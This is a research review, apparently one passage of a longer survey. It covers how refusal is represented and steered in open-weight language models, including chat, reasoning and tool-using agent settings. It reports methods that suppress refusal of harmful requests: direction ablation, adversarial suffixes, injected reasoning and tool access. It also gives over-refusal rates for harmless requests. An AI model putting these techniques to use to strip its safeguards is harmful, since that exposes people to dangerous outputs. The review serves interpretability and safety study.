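They found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still suppressed refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one. When they optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated that direction. A prompt can therefore change the model's activation along this direction, but the result doesn't show that ordinary requests do.

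Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that refusal has several distinct mechanisms, because the directions they found could be separate inputs to one mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two quantities passes a threshold, and both quantities are 2 for some request. The model refuses because the sum is 4, and removing either quantity lowers the sum to 2, which is below the threshold. The quantities are independent, since removing one doesn't change the other, but both contribute to the same sum. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited what they found.

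### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens inside a model after a researcher adds a refusal vector. They treated the model as a network of connections from the output of each attention step or MLP to the input of later ones, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the steered reply. In Gemma 2 2B, 900 of 8,790 connections (about 10%) were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. The share was similar in Llama 3.2 3B (11%) and Qwen 3 8B (8%).

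Researchers compared the difference-in-means vector on Gemma and Llama with two vectors trained in different ways. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, whereas random circuits containing a tenth of the connections would overlap by about 10%. One vector's circuit also reproduced most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice the size reproduced less than 10%.

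This supports the idea that many inputs feed one mechanism, at least for these vectors. But Cheng and colleagues added all three at the same layer, which makes some overlap more likely, and they didn't trace any of Wollschläger's independent directions.

They also separated two jobs that attention does, choosing which earlier tokens to read and passing on information from them. Steering lost 8.83% of its effect on average when they froze the choice of tokens at its unsteered values, and 64% when they froze the information passed on. Steering therefore mostly changes the information that attention passes on, whereas the adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied changed which tokens attention read, so the two can apparently change refusal in different ways.

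### Harmfulness and refusal

None of this shows what a refusal direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's judgement that a request is harmful differs from its decision to refuse. It studies Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template before the reply. The model has access to the whole instruction at both tokens.

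Ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model mostly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. Harmful requests that the model had answered grouped with other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but with other answered requests at the last template token. Harmless requests that it had wrongly refused grouped with other harmless requests at the last instruction token and with other refused requests at the last template token.

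The difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests at the instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and the later token gives a refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two.

To test the directions causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

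That result alone could mean that the refusal direction had no effect. In the opposite case, however, the model normally answered "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it seems to make negative words more likely, whatever they mean in context.

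A reader of the researchers' online post objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a model that refuses declines to answer at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, and that the vector may work shallowly, by triggering words associated with refusal. The test therefore supports the label "harmfulness" better than "refusal".

Separating harmfulness from refusal also helps explain why jailbreaks left Zou's harmfulness direction largely intact while an adversarial suffix suppressed Arditi's refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left a strong harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning method meant to tie the two directions together, also reports that they are separable.

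The activation at the last instruction token depends partly on what that token is, which is a weakness of measuring there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at this position in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the last token explained how strongly each prompt scored on the direction. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, a supposed harmfulness direction may partly detect those endings. Zhao's causal test partly guards against this, since a direction that only tracked punctuation shouldn't change an answer about harm.

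### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute computed directions for eleven categories of refusal. Some cover safety issues, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover incomplete questions, tasks the model can't do, questions that treat it as human, and harmless requests that it wrongly refuses.

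The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest. Joad and colleagues tested whether the directions also behaved differently, using 200 prompts chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. They added each direction in turn. In a separate test, they ablated each direction and counted how many of the model's original refusals disappeared.

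| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals, each direction added | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Over-refusals, each direction added | 93–100% | 70–100% | 47–100% |
| Refusals removed, each direction ablated | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Refusals removed, mixed direction ablated | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, though the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen's refusal rate at about its original 50%. The style of refusal varied. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe all this as a single control knob, but most of the refusal rates are so close to 100% that differences between directions might not show.

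Ablating most single directions, by contrast, removed few refusals, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories removed 70–87%. This matches the two-quantity example, where adding either quantity causes refusal, removing one affects only some requests, and removing the diagonal affects them all. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. A small core of features was shared across the categories, and many others were specific to one or a few.

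Some of the ablation figures are hard to explain. Ablating the direction from general safety prompts removed only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama, although the paper also says that doing so made safety refusals collapse. Arditi and colleagues got large effects in the same Llama and Qwen models.

The cosine similarities may also exaggerate how much the categories share. For ten of the eleven directions, Joad and colleagues subtracted an average from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two refusal averages $p$ and $q$ and the harmless average $n$ are equally long and at right angles to each other, measured from some common centre. Then

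$$\cos(p - n,\; q - n) = \frac{n \cdot n}{\lVert p - n\rVert\,\lVert q - n\rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Two categories with nothing in common would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. The mixed direction's success is better evidence that the categories share something.

### Abstention with matched questions

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) avoided the shared pool in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They studied abstention, which includes refusing, asking for clarification and admitting ignorance, mainly in Qwen3-4B. For each of three causes of abstention, they wrote pairs of questions that differ in one place. For ambiguity, one question is when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and its partner specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, one question names an invented novel, and its partner names a real one. For harm, one question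 is how to pick a lock, and its partner is how to plan meals.

Each direction was computed from 64 pairs and tested on 128 others. Adding the directions generally increased abstention and subtracting them reduced it, while random vectors had no clear effect. The matched pairs also gave stronger directions than unrelated sets of questions, but the test questions came from the same matching process, which may have favoured the directions from matched pairs.

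The most effective directions had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19. That is more than chance, since random vectors of this size typically fall within about 0.02 of zero, but much less than Joad and colleagues found. Even so, changing the harm or missing-knowledge direction affected all three kinds of abstention, while changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention over missing knowledge but not over harm. In one case, the model had been unsure who played a film character, but invented an actress when the harm direction was subtracted. Weakening safety refusals could therefore also make a model more likely to make things up.

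The size of the shared part remains disputed. Itai and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Son and colleagues, which also used matched questions but found that safety and knowledge refusals shared a dominant component in three models. The two studies differ in their models and templates, and nobody seems to have tested which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Counting the dimensions needed for control

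*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably cause and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number, after which control should level off. A steering attempt counts as successful only if the reply changes as intended and stays coherent.

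They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For safety refusals, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues had. One direction was enough in both models, and several ways of extracting it worked. Principal component analysis did not work on Llama, possibly because it first subtracts the average difference, which is the usual refusal direction.

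Five directions weren't enough for "refusal in general". Ablating them barely reduced refusal in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusal but also damaged the output text.

Joad and colleagues suppressed many kinds of refusal with one mixed direction, which seems to contradict this result, but the two groups mean different things by general refusal. Joad's models declined incomplete or impossible requests without being told to. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to refuse harmless questions and compared its refusals with normal answers to the same questions. They also measured activations at the end of the finished reply, while Joad and colleagues measured them before the reply began. A direction that distinguishes finished refusals from finished answers may have little to do with the decision to refuse.

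One of Wang's own results supports this explanation. The five general directions also failed to stop Llama from refusing ordinary harmful requests, which a single safety direction could do. Their failure therefore shows that these five were the wrong directions, not that refusal needs more than five dimensions. A better direction might exist outside the set.

### Which results conflict

The studies mostly agree that changing one well-chosen direction has a large effect on refusals of harmful requests, though the size of the effect depends on the model. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), inserting certain text made eight models refuse more often, and subtracting each model's refusal direction removed between 41% and 92% of the increase. Random perpendicular directions changed refusal by at most 2 percentage points. The 41% was in a Llama model, where most of the increase remained, although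 a stronger intervention might have removed more.

Wollschläger's cones are consistent with this, since one direction can be sufficient even if many others also work. The number of concepts involved is a separate question. Zhao's results are good evidence for at least two, harmfulness and something closer to the wording of a refusal. Itai's results suggest that ambiguity and missing knowledge are partly distinct from both.

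The clearest unresolved conflict is over whether refusal has one mechanism or several. Wollschläger and colleagues infer several because they found directions that don't affect each other, while Cheng and colleagues found that different vectors use nearly the same connections. Both groups studied Gemma 2 2B, so someone could trace the circuits that the independent directions use in that model. If those circuits also overlap by about 90%, the directions are probably separate inputs to one mechanism. Little overlap would be much better evidence for several mechanisms.

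## Refusal in open reasoning models and agents

The chat models of 2023 and 2024 began their replies straight away, and researchers testing refusal in them looked only at what the models wrote. Many newer open-weight models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers often connect them to tools that can send messages, change records or run code. Results from the older models may not apply to models that reason first or use tools.

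### How written reasoning changes the experiment

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and special markers separate this from the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all do this. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek also made small "distilled" models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. Outside researchers often study these because they fit on one graphics card.

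Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal at the end of the prompt because a chat model starts its reply with the next token. A reasoning model starts its reply after its reasoning, which may end thousands of tokens later. The decision to refuse could form at the end of the prompt, at the end of the reasoning, or anywhere in between.

Reasoning also gives a steering vector two ways to affect the answer. The vector changes the model's activations directly, and it can also change the written reasoning, which the model attends to when it writes the answer. To separate these effects, a researcher can steer the model while keeping its original reasoning fixed, or turn steering off and give the model the reasoning it wrote under steering.

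### Whether the reasoning affects refusal

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five answers from each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For some prompts in all four models, the standard deviation of the scores was near 0 within each chain but near 0.5 across all the answers. Some chains led almost always to refusal and others to full compliance, so the difference in scores depended almost entirely on the chain.

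This shows that the chain of thought affects the outcome, but not that the model evaluates the request as it writes. Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successive points. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite answers. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually.

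Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that reasoning contributes little to refusal. They trained a linear classifier on the activation at the first reasoning token in four models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random refusal above a random compliant answer and 0.5 is guessing. However, the classifier could partly be detecting the kinds of request that a model usually refuses. The main control does not rule this out, because it used only the text of the first reasoning token, not the prompt.

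Their better evidence comes from cutting the reasoning short and sampling several answers. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5. Its average was already below 0.2 in every model after the first fifth of the reasoning. The reasoning sometimes switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the answer.

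The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, most of which had outcomes that were settled early, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts with uncertain outcomes for their sentence-by-sentence test.

Switching reasoning on or off also makes little difference to overall refusal rates. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports changes of at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two closed models. But the overall rate can stay stable while responses to individual prompts change in both directions. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning changed the usual outcome for 3–30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model handled both harmful and harmless requests better with reasoning on.

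Yet reasoning supplied by someone else can change the model's answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gave gpt-oss-20b reasoning that treated seven harmless requests as harmful, and the model refused them all. Reasoning that argued the other way reversed six of ten refusals. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the answer does depend on the reasoning, and that the model's own reasoning seldom changes the outcome because it seldom departs from where it started.

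### Steering with the reasoning kept, removed or rewritten

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the ablation test on their four reasoning models. Ablation reduced refusal in all of them, but less reliably than in the older chat models, and scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30%. This drop makes it harder to argue that the direction is specific to refusal.

Yang, Meier and colleagues tested how steering interacts with the written reasoning of the distilled Llama 8B in *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026). They computed two difference-in-means directions, one at the end of the instruction and one at the end of the reasoning, from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. They then steered the model against refusal on 100 other harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering.

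When the researchers kept the original reasoning, steering with the instruction direction reversed 39% of the refusals, and steering with the end-of-reasoning direction reversed 43%. When they removed the reasoning, steering with the instruction direction reversed 70%. Having the model rewrite its reasoning under steering reversed 94%. Giving the model this rewritten reasoning without steering reversed 48%.

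Yang and colleagues infer that activations and written reasoning jointly maintain refusal, and their results support this. Steering alone reversed 39 refusals, rewritten reasoning alone reversed 48, and the two together reversed 94. At least 7 of those 94 reversals therefore needed both interventions, even if the 39 and the 48 were entirely different requests.

They also infer that the original reasoning counteracts steering, but this is less certain because the main comparison has no unsteered run with the reasoning removed. Some of the 70% might come from the removal itself.

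The measurements are also weak. The percentages appear to be the best results across layers, and the classifier that scored the replies agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 examples, so the gap between 39% and 43% means little. Matching stock phrases, as in Arditi's refusal score, would have been worse because it detected only 36% of the refusals in that sample.

Reasoning can also weaken refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from an activation whether the model would refuse, and tracked this refusal score through the reasoning. On harmful requests, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning in several poorly aligned models, then dropped sharply at the marker that ends the reasoning. Qwen 3's thinking model and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

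Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and weakening those heads made the models refuse more. This is better evidence than the score alone, because the classifier had learned to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies to harmless ones. A high score could therefore mean that the model recognises harm, not that it is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing do not always occur together in chat models.

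Yin and colleagues found that stopping the reasoning early also made the distilled models refuse more, whereas Yang and colleagues found that removing the reasoning made one of the same models easier to steer away from refusal. The choice of requests probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues tested only requests that the model refused, so the reasoning they removed had led to a refusal. Yin and colleagues also included requests where the model's reasoning led it to comply.

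### When the model can act

In research on agents, a model can usually answer in words or write a tool call, a structured request that software carries out. To refuse a harmful task, the model has to avoid making harmful tool calls as well as writing harmful text.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b. They kept each harmful request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. When the relevant tools were available and the instructions told the model to act, refusal rates fell by 16 to 84 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell the most, from 94% to 10%, and Gemma 4 12B's fell the least, from 94% to 78%.

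Part of the drop in refusals occurred as soon as the model could see the tools, even though it had been told to answer in prose. In the cleaner version of this test, visibility alone accounted for 23–62% of the total drop. When tools were present, the researchers measured compliance by looking for calls to the relevant functions, so a harmful answer in prose would have counted as a refusal. This suggests that the test understates the effect.

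The models still represented harm when they had tools, since a harm direction taken from ordinary chat separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. Although they represented harm, the models refused less often with tools than without them at the same level of measured harm, especially for requests that scored as less harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools change how a model converts perceived harm into refusal. But the chat and tool versions of the harm direction had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, so the models also represent harm somewhat differently in the two settings.

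Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a weaker refusal signal explains unsafe tool calls. They gave five open-weight models fictional tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. With tools, each model made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86).

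Restoring the signal to its chat level stopped only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in Gemma 3 27B, which had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call was stopped, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. Steering towards refusal strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed many harmless ones or garbled the output. The direction seems to have more effect on whether the model acts than on whether its action is safe.

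Gupta and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original chat result. Ablating the direction reduced refusal in three models but increased it in Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. They chose the layer where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart. At that layer, only one model's direction passed the side-effect check that Arditi and colleagues used, so the failures may reflect a poor choice of direction. But no layer they considered in Gemma or Mistral passed the check, so choosing another layer might not have helped in those models.

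### Potency and efficacy

A developer might tune a steering vector in chat and then use it at the same strength in an agent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, July 2026) tests this practice using two ideas from pharmacology. Potency describes how large a dose is needed to produce a given effect. Efficacy usually means the largest effect any dose can produce, and Pinto also asks whether the text is still coherent at that dose.

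Suppose that a steering vector of strength $d$ changes this share of a model's replies:

$$R(d) = E\,\frac{d^2}{d^2 + m^2}$$

Here $E$ is the maximum effect and $m$ is the dose that produces half of it. In chat, let $E = 100\%$ and $m = 10$, so a dose of 10 changes 50% of replies. In the agent, the same dose changes only 20%.

Either lower potency or lower efficacy could explain this. If potency is lower, so that $m$ is 20 in the agent and $E$ is still 100%, a dose of 10 gives 20%, and doubling the dose restores the original 50%. If efficacy is lower, so that $m$ is still 10 but $E$ is 40%, a dose of 10 also gives 20%, but doubling it gives only 32%, and no dose can produce more than 40%. A measurement at one dose can't distinguish these cases, which call for different responses.

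Pinto measured dose-response curves for vectors that change refusal, using six open-weight models in single-turn chat and in an agent loop with dummy tools. To reach the halfway point of the curve, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more steering in the agent loop than in chat. Gemma 3 12B needed 62% of its chat dose, and Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B also needed less than in chat. A dose chosen in chat would therefore be too weak for Llama in the agent loop and too strong for the other three.

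The fitted maximum effects in the two settings were within 0.013 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy was equal, because when a vector suppresses refusal, matching maxima may show only that refusals can fall to the same floor in both settings.

The usual summary, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, was misleading because it varied with the dose. In Llama, this ratio rose from 0.07 at one dose to 1.11 at another, so the same vector could look nearly useless in the agent or slightly stronger there than in chat. In one OLMo experiment, the agent's response rose almost to its maximum, then fell to about zero at very high doses as the text became incoherent. Pinto excluded that result.

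The evidence that some agents need a higher dose comes only from Llama, and Llama's shift was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. The chat prompt also contained an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so the agent loop may not explain the whole difference. Pinto had predicted that Gemma would need a higher dose in the agent, but it needed a lower one. For now, the only dependable way to find the right dose is to measure it in the agent.

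### What older chat results can support

The method used on older models still finds directions for harm and refusal that can predict behaviour in reasoning models and agents, even where changing those directions has weak or messy effects. But the claim that "a single direction mediates refusal" describes a model that starts its reply immediately and answers in words. For a reasoning model, researchers also need to specify whether the reasoning stayed fixed or changed under steering. For an agent, they need to account for tool calls, since a refusal in chat often doesn't prevent the corresponding call.

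Results from distilled models need extra caution. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documented no separate safety training for its distilled models, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety policies. Distillation may teach a small model to imitate careful reasoning without making its answers depend on that reasoning in the same way. The finding that the first sentence can determine whether a model refuses may therefore reflect distillation more than reasoning models in general.

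The largest gap in this research is in models that reason and use tools at the same time, as many current agents do. Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, and Pinto used ordinary chat models from before reasoning became common. None of these studies tested whether a chain of thought restores the refusals that disappear when tools are present, or makes a harmful tool call easier to justify.

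## Gemma 2, sparse autoencoders and the comparison with prompting

Difference-in-means finds a refusal direction by contrasting two sets of prompts that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels or a chosen contrast, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. SAEs take much more compute to train than steering vectors, so outside researchers had mostly trained them on small models. In August 2024 Google released a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, which gave anyone with the weights a ready-made list of candidate directions. Researchers soon used these SAEs to test whether steering could work as well as putting an instruction in the prompt.

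### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of weights $f(x)$, and the decoder uses those weights to rebuild the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, usually called a feature, and its entry in $f(x)$ is how active the feature is. There are many more features than coordinates in the activation. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero, so most features are off for any one token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained Google's SAEs to minimise

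$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges $\lambda$ for each.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the SAE has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, and also exactly 5 times the third. The second option has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. For the activation (3.1, 4), the third feature alone leaves a squared error of 0.0064. Using one feature still gives a lower loss unless $\lambda$ is below 0.0064, so the SAE trades a little accuracy for sparsity.

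Researchers hope that features learned this way match the concepts a model uses, since a typical piece of text involves only a few of them. But the loss does not measure whether features match concepts. To label a feature, researchers usually show another language model some passages where the feature is active and ask for a short description.

To steer with feature $j$, a researcher clamps it, which means replacing its normal activity $z_j$ with a chosen value $\alpha$. The researcher then decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything cancels except the change to that one feature:

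$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary activation steering with a direction taken from the SAE, except that the strength varies from token to token.

Some early evidence suggested that these directions could be better than hand-made ones. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Conmy and Nanda found a single anger feature in GPT-2-XL that improved on an existing steering vector for anger. Their results for steering toward weddings were mixed.

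### What Google released

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three places in each layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), and three layers of the 27B model. Together they have more than 30 million features, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many to overlap. The public website Neuronpedia hosts demos of these features, and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertises the demos as needing no code.

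Training the set of autoencoders took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, plus about 20 pebibytes of disk space for stored activations. GPT-3 needed about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and a fifth of that is about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. A chip that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would take 175,000 hours, or 20 years. At $2 an hour, renting such chips would cost about $350,000 before storage and failed runs, more than most academic groups could spend on a research tool.

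Training a single SAE takes much less compute. At the training speed Lieberum and colleagues report, one with 131,000 features would take about a day on eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips. However, the stored activations for one place in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, so a group without that much disk space would have to regenerate them during training.

The main weakness of Gemma Scope for research on refusal is that Google trained nearly all of its SAEs on base models. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the 9B chat model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions hurt its predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model. But they suspect that chat training adds some features that have little effect on the average next word. These could easily include features specific to refusal.

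Google released a successor in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned a version of every SAE on the chat models' own replies, which addresses the weakness above. They added transcoders, which approximate the computation an MLP performs instead of rebuilding a single activation. Researchers can use these to trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones. Outsiders have begun to use the new set; *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

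### Steering refusal with one feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make a model safer by amplifying refusal. They trained their own SAE with 24,576 features on one layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight chat model from Microsoft. All but O'Brien worked at Microsoft, so this wasn't outside research.

The researchers found their feature from a single refused request. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal, and the researchers tested candidates by amplifying them on 250 other prompts. They chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently and clamped it at two strengths. The table compares both strengths with the unmodified model and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying.

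| Measure | Unmodified | System prompt | Weaker clamp | Stronger clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 22% | 55% | 36% | 46% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
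| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

Steering raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 and 38 percentage points at the two clamp settings, but the side effects were severe. At the stronger setting, the model refused two-thirds of Wild Guard's harmless requests, and its MMLU score wasn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. The system prompt stopped multi-turn jailbreaks slightly better than either clamp, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, it led the model to refuse fewer single harmful requests than steering did, and it caused the most over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless questions are worded to sound dangerous.

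O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the steered model became much more likely to pick answer C. They also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, and some benchmark scores fell even further. This suggests that clamping one feature at a high value damages the model whatever the feature represents. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off: refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

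O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare the feature with a difference-in-means refusal direction, which would have taken far less work to find, so their results can't show whether the SAE contributed anything. The researchers suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt, which would avoid most of the damage on harmless requests.

### How AxBench compares the methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made the comparison with prompting that O'Brien's study lacked, though for general concepts rather than refusal. They chose the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B partly because Gemma Scope already existed for that family, and they left out the 27B model because its feature labels weren't public.

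Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tested each method at two layers per model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that contained it, and they paired these with 72 ordinary replies. The methods that needed training examples used these replies.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to tell whether a passage contains the concept. Some of the passages are deliberately misleading, such as ones that use a word from the concept in a different sense. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to bring in the concept. A language model then rates each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

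$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

AxBench scores a reply 0 if any of its ratings is 0. A fluent reply that is full of baseball but ignores the question would be rated 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, so it would score 0 rather than the ordinary average of 1.33. This matters because a strong enough vector can force almost any concept into the text. For each concept, AxBench picked each activation method's best of 14 strengths using five instructions, then tested it on five others.

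The table gives averages over the layers, with AUROC as the measure of detection.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | not tested | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
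| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting steered best overall, followed by fine-tuning. The two were about equal on the 2B model, and prompting did better only on the 9B model, which presumably follows instructions better. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, though the averages make that gap look more decisive than it was. Difference-in-means beat the SAE in 59% of comparisons on individual concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat it in 95%.

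Some methods that change activations did comparatively well. LoReFT was the best method after prompting, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also works this way. Both learn their changes from examples of the desired output. The methods that did badly mostly use a fixed direction from another source, such as a classifier or an average.

Detecting a concept also turned out to be quite different from producing it. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that detected each concept best, the detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering didn't improve. Zou and colleagues had found the same mismatch on Llama 2.

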